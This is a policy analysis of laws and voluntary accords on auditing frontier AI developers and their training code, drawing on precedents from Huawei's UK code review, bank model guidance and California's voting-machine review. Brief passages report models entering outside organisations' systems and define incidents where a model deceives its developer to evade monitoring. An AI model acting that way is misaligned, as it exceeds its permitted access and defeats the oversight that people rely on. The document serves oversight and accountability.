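California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Open projects such as Apertus and Marin, whose code anyone can read, are far below both limits.

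Each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. The public sees these documents with redactions. No outsider gets a right to source code or to an audit. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for violations such as failing to publish these documents, failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own framework.

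Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. It covers four cases:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
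- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The incidents in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems probably fall outside this definition, because nobody reported an injury and Anthropic described the models as reckless rather than deceptive. Its accidental training on chains of thought would not count either. A silent bug in a safety filter becomes reportable only after it causes harm.

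New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks, requires no audit, and gives nobody outside the company a right to read source code. Reporting deadlines are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties in New York rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

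### The audit requirement in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and parts of the EU's, as generally relying on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Illinois added independent verification with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

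The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. Source code is not on the act's list of such materials, but the list is not exhaustive. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Whether the auditor needs the code depends largely on the developer's framework, because the audit checks whether the developer followed it. If the framework says the company monitors chains of thought for signs of deception, the auditor could argue that it needs the code that assembles the graders' inputs. That code shows whether graders see the model's reasoning, and training on the reasoning would undermine the monitoring. The argument is much weaker if the framework never mentions chains of thought.

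A refusal to share the code would also be hard to punish. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its list of violations includes skipping the audit but not withholding a particular file from the auditor. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the file did not meet the act's requirements. The auditor must describe the information it reviewed, so a careful reader might at least notice what was missing.

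The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends the redacted report to the state. The act provides for access "with redactions" even when the attorney general asks for the report. If the developer has redacted the passage about its graders, the state might have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer is implementing its framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement based on an untested belief that no grader reads the model's reasoning might be exempt, at least until someone at the company has reason to doubt it.

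### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would go further by creating two levels of outside review. Large frontier developers, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones, with at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a reviewer licensed by the Department of Commerce. Both levels also have revenue thresholds.

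An audit that only checks compliance with a framework can end in a clean report even if the framework is weak. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards are adequate, and would have to report at least every six months.

Both kinds of reviewer would get timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for their work. This wording is broader than Illinois's and would plausibly cover run records and the engineers who wrote the code. The bill's access clauses do not name source code, but a developer would struggle to argue that "systems" and "all other information" exclude code the reviewer needs. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

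Three other provisions bear on code review:

- The licensed organisation must describe any limit on its ability to assess the developer, and any material restriction on its access.
- The Department of Commerce can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and both sides must keep the supporting materials for at least five years.
- Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

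Under the third provision, Anthropic's hacking incidents would have a better chance of being reportable, although the bill does not define loss of control.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the same areas. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Congress was still considering it in late October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

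### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

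1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they will audit against.

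The first layer could bring training code into an audit, because controls that monitor a model "during training" are partly code. But the third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers only whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could try to determine that from test results and interviews, without reading any code. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

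The accord also leaves these points open:

- **Access:** It does not list the records, code or staff that the auditor may see.
- **Independence:** It does not define the word, so each company can decide whether a paying partner qualifies.
- **Intent:** It does not require a written statement of how a control should behave, although the auditor has to judge the control against one.
- **Publication:** The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the four layers include no duty to tell the public or the government.
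- **Refusal:** It sets no penalty for withholding material or for leaving the accord.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to write standards, which could fill some of these gaps, though Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Until those standards exist, the companies' contracts with their auditors will determine what the auditors can read.

### Criteria that auditors can adopt voluntarily

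Illinois's audit requirement refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has written such standards for AI training code. California is trying to build a profession of AI auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The criteria will cover expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. The agency can consider poor record-keeping when it decides whether to withdraw a designation. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

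The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has more detailed criteria. Its 2025 AI Controls Matrix lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas, with guidance for different kinds of company, including model providers. It covers the training pipeline, but mainly its security and documentation. An auditor would check, for example, who can change the pipeline and whether the developer documents its models. A developer could satisfy such controls even if its reward function contained an error or only the person who wrote it understood it.

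Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities. A certificate is some evidence that a company would notice and fix problems, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular filter works.

Neither set of criteria includes a rule like the accountants' requirement that an experienced outsider be able to understand the records. An auditor could add one to the contract. For example, an engineer from outside the company could get one day to trace a published claim to the code and the run record, and report any step they could not follow.

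### Comparing the requirements

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | What the developer must document | Who may see it | Source code | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (original start date August 2026, with a delay proposed) | Design choices, training methods, data and signed test reports | National authorities | Yes, as a last resort, though perhaps not training code | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching main duties |
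| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Training process, design choices and what the model optimises for | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Yes, in an Article 92 evaluation | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, since 2025) | Risk assessments and evaluations | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for what they need to test the model | No right for evaluators | The developer must show compliance another way |
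| California SB 53 (in force) | Risk framework, model reports and incidents | The public, with redactions, and state officials | No | Up to $1 million per violation, but no audit to refuse |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same as California | The public, with redactions, and state officials | No | Up to $3 million for repeated violations, but no audit to refuse |
| Illinois act (audits from January 2028) | Risk framework, model reports and incidents | An independent auditor, and others with redactions | Only if "reasonably necessary" | Up to $3 million for repeated violations, with refusal of a single file not listed |
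| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Risk framework, model reports, incidents and responses to assessments | Auditors, licensed reviewers and federal officials | Not named, but probably within "systems" | Up to $1 million a day |
| White House Accord (voluntary, first deadline December 31, 2026) | Not specified | The external auditor and a board committee | Not specified | No penalty |
| Cloud Security Alliance and ISO criteria (voluntary) | Controls, policies and responsibilities | The auditor the developer hires | Mainly as something to protect | No certificate |

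A developer could comply fully with any of these laws or commitments using training code that no outsider can understand. California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to look at the code. In the EU, an authority can obtain code, but the Act does not require the code to be readable. The required documentation could help, but a provider can accurately describe what it intended the code to do even if a silent bug makes the code do something else.

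The FRONTIER Act comes closest to making unreadable code a problem for the developer. A licensed reviewer that could not follow the code well enough to assess a safeguard would have to report that as a limit on its work. Writing unreadable code would not itself break a rule, but the government would learn that nobody had checked the safeguard.

Developers can already bind themselves to do more than the law specifically requires. California penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, and Illinois will do so from 2028. Suppose a framework promised that every RL environment would pass a test for leaked reasoning before training, and that the developer would keep the results. An auditor in Illinois could then ask for the test, the list of environments and the results, and the developer would struggle to argue that the auditor didn't need them.

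## Why developers adopt or neglect these practices

No law yet requires training code to be readable, so a company will write it that way only if its own people think it is worth the trouble. The engineers who would do the work have the least to gain from it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made this point about the models banks use to price loans and measure risk. Its guidance warned that developers who know a model well "may not appreciate" the value of documentation, and advised banks to give them incentives to write it (OCC 2011).

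### Who pays and who gains

Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours tidying and explaining a reward function, which saves each later reader 2 hours. If nine colleagues and three auditors read it, they save 24 hours in total. The colleagues save 18 of those hours, so the company gains 8 hours overall, but the engineer has 10 fewer hours for other work.

If the team replaces the function after three months and only four colleagues have read it by then, the company has lost 2 hours by having it explained. Engineers who expect to rewrite their code soon can therefore reasonably decide not to explain it, but the rewrite may come later than they expect. Anthropic traced its largest chain-of-thought leak partly to messy code that had built up over time. The model also lasts longer than the code, so an auditor may need to understand a reward function that the team deleted a year ago.

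The calculation leaves out the public, which benefits if an auditor finds a dangerous fault but does none of the engineer's 10 hours of work. It also leaves out the chance that explaining the code exposes a bug, which could be worth far more than the hours saved.

### Secrecy, speed and lawyers

Google has argued that banks do not need to see the code of the models they buy, calling such disclosure "unnecessary and unhelpful" for judging whether a model's documentation is sufficient. It also said disclosure would deter companies from sharing their best technology with banks. The argument is fair when the customer only wants to know whether a model suits its purpose, because tests and a good description may be enough to show that. It is much weaker for claims about what the developer did, such as whether it filtered out certain data.

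Release speed is probably the most common reason developers neglect these practices, because following them is certain to take time and may not bring a benefit. Neglect can still disrupt development later, as it did when Anthropic had to freeze its RL environments for about a month.

Records can also be used against the company that keeps them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They make a similar point about risks, which could expose a company to lawsuits if published, whereas good capability scores help sell its models. Twelve of the 13 companies they scored publish tests of what their models can do, but only four test for risks before release and publish the results at launch.

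A decision log entry showing that the team chose a weaker data filter to save time is what an auditor needs, but an opposing lawyer could also use it against the company. The company's own lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody write it. However, a company with no records would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably, which is the condition for the good-faith exemption in Illinois's law.

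### What a developer gets in return

People who recommend readable code usually say it leads to fewer silent bugs, faster training of new staff and better work from AI coding agents. These benefits are plausible, but the measurements so far are limited.

| Claimed benefit | Closest measurement | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer silent bugs | Jiang and colleagues' comparison with a simple reference version caught one bug far sooner than watching the loss did | One bug on small hardware, and the gain comes from the reference version rather than from readable code in general |
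| Faster onboarding | None on AI training code | Rests on assertion |
| Better code from AI models | Programs passed more tests when Yuan and colleagues' system checked a plain-English description against the request | General and financial programs, with a model playing the user |
| Better review by AI models | Models found far fewer mismatches when they had only the code, without the paper | Scientific code, not a company's training pipeline |
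| More use by other researchers | Safety benchmarks whose code ran had more citations than papers without public code | A correlation, and code quality itself made no significant difference |

The argument that these practices help coding agents may currently be the most persuasive to managers, because agents now write much of the code. An agent starting a new session has only its instructions and the files it opens to explain the code, much like an outside auditor. A note explaining why a filter ignores dates could stop the agent from mistaking this for a bug and changing the filter. But nobody seems to have compared agents working on documented and undocumented versions of the same training pipeline.

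Internal audit gives developers another reason to adopt these practices. Under the 2011 bank guidance, internal auditors should check that teams meet the documentation standards, that the bank's list of models is complete, and that model testers have the right incentives to report faults. Staff who test models should not also evaluate the testing system. The OCC wanted the results to go to the bank's board or its delegate, so a manager who neglected the documentation could expect superiors to raise it.

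Internal auditors can read secret code without it leaving the company, which avoids the strongest objection to outside review. They also reduce the work of outside review, because the run records and explanations exist before the outside auditor arrives. The internal teams that the White House accord calls for could ask for readable code, although the accord doesn't require it. Internal auditors can't replace outside ones, because they work for the company whose claims they check.

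### What companies disclose about code and methods

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company up to 100 points, one for each piece of information it discloses. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

Much of the latest drop may come from changes to the index itself. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies. Only seven submitted reports on themselves, down from 14 in 2024, so the researchers had to collect public information on the other six.

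The questions about code and training methods are better evidence of a trend because they stayed largely the same. Roughly half of the companies now disclose the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than before. Some companies have also stopped disclosing information they once published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

| Information disclosed in the 2025 index | Companies out of 13 |
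|---|---|
| Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
| Training stages and their objectives | Roughly half |
| Code and prompts for repeating capability tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Code and prompts for repeating risk tests | 1 (IBM) |
| Code and prompts for repeating tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The index accepts code that differs from a company's internal version, so even IBM's point for code does not show that outsiders can review the code IBM ran.

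Some disclosures on the scoring sheets contain little detail. *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, gives OpenAI no point for describing its data processing as "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The sheet's example of a good answer lists six steps in order, including the removal of text that overlaps with tests. A developer could write such a list in an afternoon, and an auditor could check each step against the code.

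IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from this range that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since companies are neither required to disclose nor prevented from doing so. IBM also probably had less to protect than a company at the frontier, which may also explain its high score. It estimates that its model with 8 billion weights cost about $10 million in total. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all landed in the middle of the ranking. They seem to want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one.

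The index covers models from the first half of 2025, before the embedded evaluators arrived. Those agreements give a few auditors more access but don't necessarily make more information public, so they alone would not raise these scores.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

Other industries have had outsiders check secret code or models for much longer. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre for this purpose in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed high-level British security clearance, and a board led by Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), oversaw the work.

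The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. Its budget was 60 percent higher than in 2017, partly because it moved to a new building. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies.

Phone equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a company builds from its source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) found that nobody could be confident that the source code the centre had read was the code behind the binaries in British networks, so the reviewers might have spent years studying the wrong code.

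Huawei's builds were hard to repeat because of disorder rather than deception. The company built its software on machines that still held leftovers from earlier builds, used some tools that could produce different output from the same input, and kept poor track of versions. The centre did repeat the build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version. The board added that a match would show only that the centre had read the right code, not that the code was secure or well written.

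AI auditors face the same gap between the training code they read and the weights a company releases. Huawei's case suggests that developers should close this gap early. The British side had wanted the code it reviewed to match the software Huawei shipped from the start, but after eight years Huawei was still far from providing that match.

In response to the defects, Huawei announced a plan to spend $2 billion over five years on its software engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei supplied matching source code for eight product builds and fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. But the centre's work still pointed to "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering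 that year.

The case also shows that code due to be replaced soon can stay in use for years. Many Huawei circuit boards used an old operating system that was about to lose ordinary support. In 2018, the oversight board and the phone companies called long-term reliance on it unacceptable. At the end of 2020, about a quarter of the affected circuit boards were still in use and needed an update.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* notes that in July 2020 the British government decided that Huawei equipment must be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate cause was tighter US trade restrictions on Huawei, not the code review. The NCSC feared that, under those restrictions, it could no longer give enough assurance about some future products.

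### Bank models that a stranger should understand

The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, is the closest of the three cases to a rule about readable records. It called for documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is similar to the accountants' test, in which the reader is an experienced auditor with no connection to the work, but the bank guidance does not specify how skilled the unfamiliar reader should be.

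Banks bore the cost, and there seems to be no good public figure for it. The guidance acknowledged that documentation takes time and effort. Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models and have independent staff test them. If a bank couldn't see the code of a model it bought from a supplier, it could rely more on testing.

The rules appear to have changed ordinary practice. In 2011, regulators told banks they should keep an inventory of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, describes keeping one as common industry practice. This is weak evidence of a change, because the new guidance generally describes practices instead of prescribing them.

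The replacement is much weaker on documentation. It no longer mentions unfamiliar readers and says only that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management". It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG, the accounting firm, the regulators plan to ask for public comment on such models.

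A bank that uses a language model therefore has no specific guidance from these regulators on documenting it, just as such models become common. The regulators attributed the revision to 15 years of experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Banks that had complied with the outsider test since 2011 may keep doing so out of habit, but this is not guaranteed.

### California's voting machines

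California took a faster and cheaper approach in 2007, when its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired computer scientists through the University of California to examine the state's voting systems. Some teams read the source code, some tried to break into the machines, and others studied the documents. The teams shared their findings, so a weakness found by trying to break in could help the source code reviewers find the faulty code.

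The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007) put the cost of reviewing the state's voting systems at about $1.8 million, or about $262,000 per system, which the vendor and the state would split. The total was roughly 0.4 percent of the approximately $450 million the state had spent or set aside for voting equipment. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the teams fully examined only three systems.

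In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quotes Matt Blaze, who led one of the code teams, as finding "significant, deeply-rooted security weaknesses in all three vendors' software". Schneier also quotes Matt Bishop, one of the two lead investigators, who called lack of time the study's major problem. The plan gave each team a minimum of three weeks to examine its systems and draft a report, so the reviewers may well have missed things.

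Bowen acted on the findings within days of the public hearing. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that she withdrew approval from all three vendors' systems and restored it with new security conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touch-screen machines only for early voting and for voters with disabilities on election day, when each polling place could have one. They had to count every vote from those machines by hand.

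AI auditors could copy the way the review handled secrecy. Reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements and worked at secure sites. The state then published a separate code report for each vendor. The California Secretary of State still has these reports online, along with a statement from the other lead investigator on how the teams protected sensitive details.

### Which pressures could work on AI developers

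In California, the law let the secretary of state inspect approved systems at any time, charge the vendor and withdraw approval. ES&S, a fourth vendor, was late in supplying its InkaVote Plus system for review, so Bowen withdrew approval, although the company had handed over everything by the time she announced the decision. A code report followed in October, and the state gave conditional approval in January 2008. The bank guidance set a higher standard for records than California did, but later regulators could weaken it without a new law. A legal duty seems to work best when refusal has an immediate consequence and officials cannot quietly relax the rule.

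Procurement was just as important. California's counties could not use a voting machine without state approval, and Huawei accepted the British centre because it wanted to sell to British phone companies. A government that buys AI models could make access to certain code a condition of the contract. It would have less leverage than California had, because a frontier developer has many other customers. The condition would have to be narrow enough to check, such as a requirement that an auditor be able to trace the developer's claims about data filtering to the code and run records.

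None of the three cases involved insurance, which remains untested as an incentive for these practices. An insurer could offer a developer a lower premium for keeping complete run records, as some insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. But it would need to know how much the records reduce losses, and large AI accidents are too rare for anyone to have good figures.

Customers can influence developers even without a regulator's threat. The top three companies in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This does not prove that their customers asked for openness, and one company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses. Customer demand also seems to do little to get code published, since IBM was the only one of the three to publish code that lets others train its model. Phone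 companies in Britain did more than most customers could, helping to set the centre's priorities and joining the NCSC in rejecting Huawei's plan for repairing one of its main products. Investors played no visible part in any of the cases.

Publication norms are the easiest way to influence developers, and they have some effect. When the index's researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, discussing draft scores with companies raised their final scores by almost 10 points on average. But participation was voluntary, and half as many companies sent reports in 2025 as in 2024. Norms among researchers are also weak, because researchers do not seem to choose benchmarks for the quality of their code.

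Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people use the models, so it is not clear that signing has made training code easier to review.

### Audits that reassure without checking

Critics worry that auditing becomes a ritual in which the auditor ticks boxes, the company displays the certificate, and the public trusts the product more than it should. This has happened with voting machines. California required machines to pass federal testing before it would approve them, but attack teams in the state's 2007 review broke into machines that had passed. Debra Bowen, then California's secretary of state, described voters and counties as victims of the federal process.

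A small calculation shows the danger. Suppose 30 percent of training pipelines have a serious flaw, and a superficial audit catches one flawed pipeline in ten and passes all the sound ones. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is:

```
0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28
```

The audit has lowered the risk from 30 percent to 28, so anyone who takes the pass as proof of safety would have been better off without it.

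An accurate audit can also mislead people if they forget what it covered. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the British centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Its 2018 audit had no high- or medium-priority findings. In the annual report that included this result, the NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Both statements were sound, but a headline about a clean audit would have misled readers about the equipment.

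Some audits do produce bad news, and they are arranged differently from the ritual audits that critics describe. In Britain and California, the reviewers read the code themselves, they could publish a poor result without the vendor's permission, and the result went to somebody with power over sales. The British board's 2019 report offered only limited assurance and publicly explained why. The Federal Reserve made a similar point in its letter introducing the 2011 bank guidance, saying that a useful challenge to a model depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". A hired auditor who can't read training code lacks the competence, and one whose report goes only to the client may lack the influence.

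For AI audits, a developer could answer the objection with evidence. The auditor can plant known faults in a copy of the code, publish how many the review caught, and list what nobody checked. Over several years, readers can also see whether the auditor has ever reported a serious problem at any company.

The auditor's incentives are the hardest part of the Huawei arrangement to copy. Huawei's UK security evaluation centre agreed its annual budget with Huawei, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had the final say over which products it examined. In 2021 the oversight board objected that a contractual matter had limited this power in practice. When an AI developer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and picks the code under review, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.
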